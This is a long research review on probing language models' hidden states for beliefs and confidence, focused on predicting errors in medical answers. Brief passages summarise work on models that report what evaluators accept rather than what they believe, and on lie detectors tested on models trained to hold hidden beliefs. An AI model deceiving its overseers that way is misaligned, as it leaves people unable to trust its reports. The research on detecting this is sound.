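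*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can satisfy the constraints without tracking truth. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the patient arrived on a Monday. A probe could give p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 for Monday patients, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 for everyone else. Each pair adds up to 1 and its smaller member is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. This probe is perfectly coherent, but it tracks the day of arrival rather than whether the patient has pneumonia.

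The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. CCS accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many probes identified the added word every time. The word is the same in both versions of a question, so it can't distinguish them by itself, but its combination with the answer can. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how irrelevant features mislead unsupervised probes in this indirect way.

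In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A referring doctor's suspected diagnosis in a medical record might have the same effect. More coherence constraints may not help, because a model that can simulate Alice could represent her beliefs coherently too. Probes trained on labels worked well in all the experiments. These experiments used old models, but the proof applies to any model.

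CCS is also unsuited to measuring how strongly a model believes something, even if it can identify what the model believes. For a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia, the accurate readings of 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for no pneumonia give a loss of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this pushes the probe towards extreme values whatever the model's degree of belief.

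### True, false and neither

Both kinds of probe usually sort every statement into true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is one of three mistaken assumptions behind earlier truth probes. Placing truth and falsehood at opposite ends of a single direction leaves no room for statements about which the model has no information. The second assumption is that researchers' labels match what the model has learned, although the model may never have encountered the drug a statement describes. The third is that the last token contains all the relevant information.

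Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that examines every token and gives separate probabilities for true, false and neither. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their three datasets has 5,903 statements about what real drugs treat, such as the false claim that zolpidem, a sleeping pill, is for angina. Another 1,000 statements use invented names, as in "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", and these count as neither true nor false.

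Two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe did better, including on datasets it was not trained on. Its directions for true and false were nearly unrelated rather than opposite. Their effective dimension was 1.93, where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are unrelated.

To test use, the researchers shifted the hidden state just before the end of a statement and measured whether this changed the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the new probe and 0.16 for a simple two-way probe. Another two-way probe reached 0.41 even though it classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly to other datasets, which also suggests that a probe can meet the standard of use without meeting the others.

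A "neither" reading would be valuable in medical advice because a probability of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the model has no information about the drug, and a doctor would want to know which. But invented names are an easy case. The probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar words, which would not help with a real drug that the model has learned only a little about. The new method also doesn't fully solve the problem with labels. If the database lists an obscure drug as a treatment for tumours, the training label is "true" whether or not the model has learned this.

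### Belief as behaviour

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two related philosophical views, dispositionalism and interpretationism, on which having a belief depends on how a system is disposed to act. Neither view requires an internal direction for belief, and an observer can attribute a belief without knowing anything about the system's inner structure. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such accounts work for people, but they look inside language models because they think a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs.

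Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the behavioural view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models data on 500 people from a US health survey and asked 16 questions about each person's risk of chronic kidney disease. Three questions were about how likely the disease was, and thirteen called for a decision, such as whether to order a test. The researchers used the answers to some of the questions to infer a single number for each person, the model's supposed belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

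Some of the decisions were equivalent in theory. A bet that wins four points if the person has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The same threshold applies if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail, came close to using the right threshold in each version. The small Gemma 3 4B was much less consistent.

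Across kidney disease and two non-medical tasks, predictions for the most capable models ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. One stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. If belief is a matter of behaviour, asking a capable model may work nearly as well as any probe. This is consistent with the finding that stated confidence is a poor guide to errors, because Smolin and Wilder checked whether a model's outputs agreed with each other. A model that doubled every patient's risk could pass this check if it acted on the doubled figures.

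Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. One system might report what it believes while another reports what its evaluators would accept, and the two could give identical answers throughout training. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the systems would act differently in some other situation, but testers may never find that situation.

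In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Detectors based on hidden states did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

### Predicting errors without a belief

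A probe can be useful even if its readings are not beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes.

Recalibration raises a similar problem. Suppose two hospitals use the same probe to predict whether a model's answers are right, and each recalibrates it on its own past cases. The same raw score might become 0.9 at the hospital with easier cases and 0.7 at the other. Both figures can be well calibrated, yet they come from identical hidden states, so they can't both be the model's own degree of confidence.

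Herrmann and Levinstein agree that trusting an AI system does not always require measuring its beliefs. A probe's warning that an answer is probably wrong helps a doctor whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. But the doctor can't conclude from the warning that the model "knew" the answer was wrong. Uniformity still matters in practice, because a probe can fail on a type of question that was missing from its training data.

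### The patient's condition and the model's accuracy

Most probes for checking advice estimate whether the model's answer is correct, which is different from measuring what the model believes about the patient. If a model puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.2, it should give the answer "no pneumonia" a 0.8 chance of being right and the answer "pneumonia" a 0.2 chance. Researchers can tell which one a probe measures by replacing "no pneumonia" with "pneumonia" and taking the reading again. A reading about the patient should stay at 0.2, while a reading about the answer should fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The same distinction applies in law, between a belief about who will win a case and an estimate of whether the model's prediction is right.

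Once we know how a model answered a yes-or-no question, we can calculate the probability that the correct answer is yes from the probability that the model is right, and vice versa. But a probe can estimate the model's accuracy without detecting any belief about the patient. The models that Testoni and Calixto tested did far worse in speech-language pathology than in other specialties, so a probe that recognized only the specialty could predict many of their errors.

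The test for whether the model uses a reading also depends on what the reading is about. Lowering a reading about the patient should change the diagnosis or treatment the model recommends. If the reading is the model's estimate of its own accuracy, lowering it should make the model hedge or decline to answer. Researchers can test this by altering the hidden states.

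## Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions inside the model

When a model overstates its confidence, it may have no better estimate, or its hidden states may contain one that it doesn't express in its text. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the hidden states do contain a better estimate. They found one direction in the hidden states that predicts how often a model answers a question correctly, and a nearly perpendicular one that predicts the confidence it states. They then used the first direction to correct the stated confidence, with good results on mathematics problems. However, the near-right angle between the directions is weak evidence for their explanation, and other experiments suggest that confidence in an answer forms later in the text than the point they examined.

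### Probes for accuracy and for stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Their questions came from MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They used three prompts. In the answer-only prompt, they asked the model to solve the problem and did not mention confidence. In the confidence-only prompt, they asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100 and told it not to try. In the joint prompt, they asked for the rating and then the solution. They probed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

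The researchers measured accuracy by having the model answer each question 50 times and taking the share of right answers. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict this success rate. Ridge regression is a linear probe without a sigmoid, trained to minimize squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The standard score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in success rates that its predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

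On new questions, the accuracy probe reached an R² of 0.55, and a similar probe for the rating under the confidence-only prompt reached 0.85. At layer 21, the accuracy readings also correlated at 0.80 with binned success rates. That corresponds to an R² of 0.64, so 0.55 is the safer figure. These numbers come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, but Miao and Ungar say the pattern holds in all three families.

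The hidden state therefore contains a good deal of information about whether the model will succeed. That information may reflect the wording of the question, which can indicate how hard it is, rather than a self-assessment. Miao and Ungar report no text baseline, but Ghosh and colleagues ran one on their Qwen2.5 models, which included the same base model. Their probes also used the hidden state at the last prompt token, though they predicted whether ten sampled answers would agree, not whether they would be right. For the base model on easier MATH problems, the probe's AUROC at its best layer was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a classifier that used only the words. On trivia about obscure subjects, the figures were 0.94 and 0.88. The hidden states added some information, but much of the signal was already in the wording.

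### The angle between the directions

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two probes agree:

cosine(u, v) = u·v / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine similarity between the accuracy weights and the stated-confidence weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, which would explain why its stated confidence is unreliable.

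However, a cosine this small is unremarkable. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so the typical difference is about 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 shows that the probes don't share a direction, but an accuracy probe would probably also be nearly perpendicular to a probe for whether the question mentions a river. The same objection applies to *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), which treats a cosine of 0.007 as confirming that a model's signal for detecting errors is independent of what it knows.

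Probes with perpendicular weights can also give identical readings. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the accuracy probe reads the first while the confidence probe reads the second. The cosine between their weights is zero, but if the two numbers are equal for every question, the readings always match.

A probe's weights also don't have to point in the direction that the model uses. Ridge regression picks the weights that predict best, and these often serve partly to cancel out unrelated variation. Miao and Ungar also tried defining a direction more simply, as the average hidden state for high values minus the average for low values. Under the confidence-only prompt, the accuracy and confidence directions defined this way had a cosine of 0.26 at layer 21, so the apparent separation depends partly on how researchers define the directions.

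With the joint prompt, the cosine between these simpler directions fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But they recorded the hidden state before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the rating first, so the change must come from the instruction to solve the problem. A negative cosine also doesn't prove that the model states more confidence on questions it gets wrong, and Miao and Ungar give no calibration results for the joint prompt that would settle this. They do report that steering confidence up or down under the joint prompt damaged the model's answers, which is a practical reason to ask for the rating separately.

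### Do larger sets of directions overlap?

Comparing two single directions could miss a relationship spread across several, so Miao and Ungar compressed the hidden states to 200 dimensions and extracted ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence.

The average angle between the two sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets of the same size. This measure has the same weakness as the cosine, because we would expect almost any two unrelated properties to be about as far apart as random directions.

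Canonical correlation addresses the example of the two matching numbers by finding the combination of accuracy directions and the combination of confidence directions whose readings correlate most strongly across questions. The correlation would be 1 if the readings always matched, but the highest value at any layer was 0.40, and most layers gave 0.23 to 0.36. Miao and Ungar also erased one set of directions and checked how well the remaining numbers predicted the other property. The probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% without the confidence directions. Most of the information that predicts one property is therefore separate from the information that predicts the other.

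These tests cover only part of the accuracy signal. The ten accuracy directions explained 17 to 28% of the variation in success rates, excluding the small part they shared with confidence. The original accuracy probe explained 55%, so the comparison may have missed much of the information that probe used.

If a model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, good probes for the two must also give weakly related readings. The separate directions inside the model may therefore reflect the miscalibration rather than cause it. To show that the model has an accuracy estimate and fails to report it, researchers would need evidence that the model uses the accuracy direction for something. Miao and Ungar altered only the confidence direction, so their results do not show that the model uses the accuracy direction.

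### Steering the statement towards the probe reading

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. To find a vector for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar used eleven versions of the confidence-only prompt. Ten contained a note designed to move the rating, such as an instruction to assume that the answer is probably wrong. For each question they compared the versions that produced high ratings with those that produced low ones, and then averaged over questions:

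v = average over questions of (mean h for ratings above 75% − mean h for ratings below 25%)

Each subtraction involves only one question, so topic and difficulty cancel out. The notes do not cancel out because they made the ratings vary, and the vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to sound modest or assured.

During generation, the method changes the hidden state at the chosen layer to

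new h = h + s·n·v / (length of v)

where n is the average length of hidden states at that layer and s is the strength. At s = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical hidden state, which is a large change. On MATH, Mistral's average rating was 65% without steering, 23% at s = −0.75 and 99% at s = 0.75. A vector built only from MATH questions also worked on the other question sets, although for Qwen on MMLU it moved the average rating only from 58% to 69% over the same range of strengths. The confidence direction clearly affects what the model states.

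The first stage of the full method applies the accuracy probe to the question under the answer-only prompt and recalibrates the probe's output with isotonic regression. If the result is 40%, for example, the second stage sets the steering strength so that the model will state about 40%. To choose that strength, Miao and Ungar had tested values from −2 to 2 on a separate set of questions and recorded the average rating at each. They then applied the chosen strength under the confidence-only prompt, sampled 50 ratings and averaged them.

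| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier, unsteered | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

These results are for MATH only. The Brier scores are question-level, so they are lower than scores against single answers would be.

The improvement is large, but as in Kale's tests, only the probe-based ratings benefited from marked answers. Miao and Ungar don't test recalibrated stated confidence or score the probe reading itself, which the steered rating is meant to reproduce. A provider with access to the hidden states could skip the steering and show users the probe's number. Like any question-level estimate, the steered rating can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

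A model's stated confidence can also become better calibrated without any estimate of accuracy. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced its answer with the right one, and traced which components reduced its tendency to give high ratings. They then adjusted the ten most important components in the same way for every question. This lowered Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.492 to 0.111.

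For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. A model that always stated 20% confidence and was right 20% of the time would score almost the same, so the method may only have lowered every confidence rating towards the model's average accuracy.

### How a model forms its confidence in an answer

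Miao and Ungar's confidence-only prompt contains no answer to judge. A patient or client usually wants to know how confident the model is in advice it has already given. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studies that case. Its main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and questions from TriviaQA. The prompt shows the question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, then lists ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and ends with "Confidence:".

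The model could work out its confidence at the final colon from the question and answer, or it could do so while processing the answer and store the result until it reaches the request for a rating. Changing the hidden state at the line break after the answer can help distinguish these possibilities. That state cannot depend on the request, because no token draws on later text. If changing it changes the rating in a systematic way, the model must have formed something like a confidence signal before the request.

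Kumaran and colleagues raised and lowered a model's confidence rating by steering its hidden states. Steering at the line break had the most effect in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the final colon had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. They also copied the line-break state from a question with a low rating into a question with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying the state from another question with a high rating did not have this effect.

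In a different test, replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered the confidence rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one layer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

To trace how information reaches the confidence rating, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. This order suggests that the model gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

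This is probably not the only route, since restoring the line break recovered only about a quarter of the confidence. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning, erasing the stored state had no effect, possibly because the end of the reasoning contained the same information.

The hidden state at the line break carries information about stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities don't. Six summaries of those probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state accounted for a further 38%. Even so, stated confidence predicted errors less well than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

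Probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from tokens where steering had no effect, another case where the model does not seem to use information that a probe can read. Steering at the last token before the answer, the token Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads, also did not change the confidence rating Gemma gave afterwards. What their probe detects may therefore have little effect on the confidence a model states about a finished answer.

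### Confidence and declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its choice to answer or abstain. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded both the model's stated confidence and the output probability of the chosen option, recalibrated on separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

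GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its recalibrated output probability from the first round predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did. The model had no option to abstain in that round, so the probability can't have been a by-product of the decision. In all four models, adding stated confidence improved the prediction of abstentions further, although stated confidence predicted correctness less well than output probability did (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75).

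The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers built the steering vector. They contrasted questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions where the margin was small, so adding the vector should move probability away from abstaining, the fifth option, almost by construction. Since the model picks the most probable option, the shift in these probabilities accounts for most of the change in its choices, as expected. As the share of questions answered rose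 from 33.5% to 93%, the share of those answers that were right fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the abstentions had not prevented many more wrong answers than right ones.

The same team also fitted probes to Gemma's hidden state at the last token before its answer. The probes predicted stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and recalibrated output probability with an R² of 0.58, and the predictions were largely independent. Adding the hidden state to the output probability raised the R² for stated confidence by 0.27. This supports Miao and Ungar's view that hidden states contain more than one kind of confidence information.

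However, the probe's AUROC for correctness was only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of output probability. The information the correctness probe added to the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Gemma's decision to abstain seems to depend on signals related to confidence, and there is no sign that these signals reflect a more accurate internal estimate.

### Whether a model knows that it is wrong

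Miao and Ungar write that a model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites their result as evidence of a "readout failure", in which a good internal signal exists but does not reach the text. The weak correctness probe in Gemma is evidence against this as a general claim, but it does not contradict their data. Miao and Ungar predicted success rates over 50 attempts on questions of widely varying difficulty, while the Gemma probe predicted the outcome of one attempt at a hard multiple-choice question. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its hidden state need not show which guesses will be correct.

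A low reading before the model answers also can't show that it has recognized an error, because there is no answer yet.

Kumaran and colleagues' study of error detection provides better evidence. Gemma 3 27B judged its own finished answers to 7,227 trivia questions, accepting 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At its accuracy of 75.5%, 1,000 answers would include 245 errors. The model would flag about 78 of these and miss 167, and it would also flag about 15 right answers. A flag is therefore good evidence of an error, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

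A probe of Gemma's internal state at the line break after the answer predicted which wrong answers Gemma would flag with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a predictor built from output probability and stated confidence. That state also helps determine whether Gemma flags an answer. When the researchers scrambled the answer, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to detect errors, and restoring the line-break state recovered about 74% of it. Erasing that state alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer contained similar information.

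In this sense, Gemma's internal state does reflect some of its errors before anyone asks about them. But the 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not the truth, and the verdict was wrong for most of the errors. Because Gemma is strongly biased towards accepting its answers, some of the errors it accepts may still have lower probe readings than correct answers do. If so, a probe with a stricter cut-off could catch errors that Gemma accepts.

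Detecting an error also does not mean that the model has the right answer available. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. The probe predicted only weakly which replacements would be right (AUROC 0.61), and stated confidence predicted this hardly better than chance.

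## Predicting errors in answers to medical questions

Probes can predict some of a model's errors on medical exam questions, but how well they do so depends heavily on the model and the exam. In open models of up to 32 billion parameters, AUROC on a single exam ranges from about 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.86. Scores that pool several sets of questions vary less, partly because a probe can distinguish the sets. Most probes also do worse on questions from a source they weren't trained on, and there is little evidence on questions that patients wrote.

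### Reading the model before it answers

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA had extra training on medical text, while Llama 3.1 is a general-purpose model. Each model answered about 21,000 questions. Roughly half came from MedQA, a collection of US licensing exam questions, and a quarter from MedMCQA. The rest came from PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research papers.

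The linear probe reads the neurons inside one layer's feed-forward network instead of the residual stream, and estimates the chance that the answer will be wrong. According to the main text, it reads them at the last token of the prompt, but according to the appendix, it reads them at the first token of the answer. This matters because the first token of the answer may already be the chosen letter. However, the appendix also gives results for the prompt alone, and they are almost as good, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 compared with 0.77 to 0.86.

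Before a model starts answering, its internal state can reflect the question's topic, how rare the drug names are, and anything else that makes the question hard for that model, but not a mistake it makes later while writing. Longer answers leave more undecided at this point, but if the model answers with a letter straight away, its state at the last prompt token already determines the probability of each letter, so the probe may also detect when two options are almost equally likely.

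Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had the same Llama model reason through each MedQA question ten times. Liu then tested whether a probe could pick out, among the wrong responses, those to questions the model usually got right. At the end of the prompt, the probe was correct 54.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the response, its balanced accuracy was 62.3%.

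### Differences between question sets

Vankadaru and colleagues' main results pool all the questions, although error rates varied widely between sets. Meditron got 74% of MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of those in the automatically generated part of PubMedQA. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the kind of question.

The study's error counts are enough to calculate how much this could explain. The fourth column below gives the AUROC of a hypothetical predictor that scores each question using only the error rate of the set it came from.

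| Model | Wrong answers | Probe, all sets | Question set alone | Probe, MedQA only | Probe, MedMCQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 44.6% | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.661 | 0.722 |
| Meditron-7B | 55.7% | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.582 | 0.612 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57.3% | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.859 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing only which exam a question came from predicts errors nearly as well as the probe does, and within either exam the probe is not much better than chance. Both models got about 74 to 75% of MedQA questions wrong, which is what guessing among four options would produce. If they were mostly guessing, there was little for a probe to predict.

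Llama's results are much stronger, because its probe also ranks answers well within each exam. But Llama got 22% of MedMCQA questions wrong, compared with about 9% for GPT-5 in Boie and colleagues' tests. These experiments don't show whether a stronger model's errors would be harder or easier to detect.

Vankadaru and colleagues also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.020 to 0.040, so on this mixture of questions a reading of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance of error. But a predictor based only on which question set each question came from would also be almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.168 for PMC-LLaMA, slightly better than the probe's 0.171, and 0.153 for Llama, clearly worse than the probe's 0.119. The study does not report calibration for individual exams, where the readings could be too high or too low even if these deviations cancel out over the whole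 mixture.

How useful the probe is also depends on how many false alarms a clinic can accept. With a cut-off that catches 80% of Llama's errors, 47% of the flagged answers are wrong. In 1,000 answers with 208 errors, the probe would flag about 353, of which 166 would be wrong and 187 right.

### Random neurons

To test whether only a few neurons are useful for predicting errors, the researchers ranked neurons by how well each one separated right from wrong answers, then compared probes using the top neurons with probes using random ones. The top neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50. With 500 random neurons, AUROC was 0.763 to 0.859, within 0.007 of the best result for each model.

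Random sets of 500 neurons did better than the whole layer, which scored 0.739 to 0.815. The whole-layer probe probably overfit, because it had to learn a weight for each of 11,008 or 14,336 neurons from only about 17,000 training examples.

Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry overlapping information about errors. Pooling the question sets makes this less certain, because any few hundred neurons probably also carry enough information to distinguish a research abstract from an exam case. The single direction along which the neurons' activity varied most had an AUROC of 0.774 for Meditron and 0.763 for PMC-LLaMA, within 0.01 of what predicting errors from the question set alone would give. The conclusion is safer for Llama, since 500 random neurons scored 0.859 and the question set explains much less.

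### Steering the model away from errors

If a probe can predict an error from a model's activity, changing that activity might prevent the error. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this on held-out questions with three targets: the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation in its activity, and the direction between the average activity for right answers and for wrong ones. As controls, they changed random neurons and unrelated directions.

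In 16 combinations of model and question set, no targeted change did significantly better than the controls. Changing the selected neurons moved the study's measure of the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. Stronger changes did not make correct answers more likely. Some of the 16 tests had little chance of detecting an effect. For example, Llama made only 89 errors on the automatically generated part of PubMedQA, and a fifth of those is about 18. The null result is more convincing for the two exams, where errors were common.

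Liu's experiments help rule out the explanation that the changes were too weak. Liu tested 29 versions of steering on 1,273 MedQA questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the three versions Liu examined closely, steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers and did more harm than good. Adding the general direction that distinguished right answers from wrong ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A small trained network that altered the hidden states more flexibly raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Correction may therefore be possible, but this is one modest gain among many attempts.

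These failures show that a signal can be readable from a model without being useful for controlling it, but they don't show that the model ignores the signal. If a model never learned the right drug, lowering its internal signal of error risk won't enable it to name that drug. The tests also measured only whether the answers were right, so they would not detect a signal that makes the model hedge or decline to answer.

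A probe can still help decide which answers to withhold. Liu's correctness probe, applied to the finished response, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The model's stated confidence ranked answers about as well (0.635), but asking for it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

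### Three alternatives to a plain probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, change a model's input so that signs of error are easier to read from its hidden states. They insert a few trainable vectors, often about five, into the input as if they were extra words. Training adjusts these vectors together with the weights of a linear probe while the model stays fixed, so the vectors in effect become a learned instruction.

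The study used 8,000 MedQA questions for training and 1,273 for testing. For Qwen3 32B, the AUROC rose from 0.737 with a plain linear probe to 0.838 with the study's method. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.700 to 0.734. For the 0.6-billion-parameter version, both methods were close to chance (0.514 and 0.519), perhaps because a model that small mostly guesses on this exam. The study gives no calibration figures.

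With this method, the model processes the question and answer again with the added vectors, so the probe reads hidden states from this second pass rather than those that produced the answer. One model can also check another's answers. In tests on trivia, Qwen3 32B was usually the best at detecting errors in other models' answers as well. Part of the signal therefore seems to come from the checking model's knowledge about the question.

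Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, measure how hard it is to dislodge an answer. Their method, CCPS, takes the last-layer hidden state h that produced a token of the answer and finds the direction d in which that token's probability falls fastest. It then pushes the state along that direction in five steps:

new h = h + ε·d, with ε = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20

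The method calculates the new token probabilities at each step. If a small push is enough to change the model's choice from B to C, the answer is unstable. A small neural network converts 75 such measurements into a probability that the answer is right.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained CCPS on general question sets and tested it on MMLU, whose 57 subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. On four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, ECE was 0.058 to 0.065 and AUROC was 0.771 to 0.833. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing a letter, ECE was 0.067 to 0.087 and AUROC fell to between 0.664 and 0.714. These figures are averages over all subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about medicine.

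The calibration was good even though the test questions came from a different source than the training questions. The lead over older methods is less certain. Plain probes trained on the same data had an AUROC of about 0.50 on the multiple-choice questions, which may be due to the change of questions or to a problem in how the researchers trained the probes. Many of the 75 measurements come directly from output probabilities, so the results don't show how much the hidden states add.

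*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (2025) presents PING, a set of tools for training probes to make their own predictions. Tatonetti Lab's *Pingkit* software implements PING. In its worked example, a probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 learns from 5,000 MMLU questions to predict which of four letters is correct. The probe's confidence therefore applies to its own answer, which may differ from the model's. If the model answers B while the probe gives 0.7 to C and 0.2 to B, a patient checking the model's answer needs the 0.2, but calibration figures for the probe's answers measure the reliability of confidences like the 0.7.

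On benchmarks that included MedMCQA, PING reduced ECE by up to 96% compared with the models' ordinary answers. The study also tested a model whose developers had trained it to withhold medical information. Its written answers to MedMCQA questions were never correct, but the probe recovered 87% of the lost performance. Hidden states can therefore contain medical knowledge that safety training keeps out of the text, but a model that gives an ordinary wrong answer may never have had the knowledge.

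### From exam questions to patients' questions

Probes often fail on questions from a different dataset than the one they were trained on. In Vankadaru and colleagues' tests, a Llama probe trained on MedQA had an AUROC of 0.821 on MedMCQA but only 0.608 on the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA. Meditron's probes scored 0.51 to 0.53 when trained on one exam and tested on the other. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on trivia and mathematics and tested them on MedQA. The AUROC was 0.527 with the added vectors and 0.512 without them.

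A new question set can differ in style, subject and the kind of wrong answers it contains. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied these factors separately. They took 500 MedQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write four versions: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinical note and internet slang. They then asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct and probed the hidden state at the end of that question, so the probe judged answers from the exam instead of predicting the model's own errors.

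| Change from the training questions | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unseen medical specialties | about 0.03 |
| Different writing style | about 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
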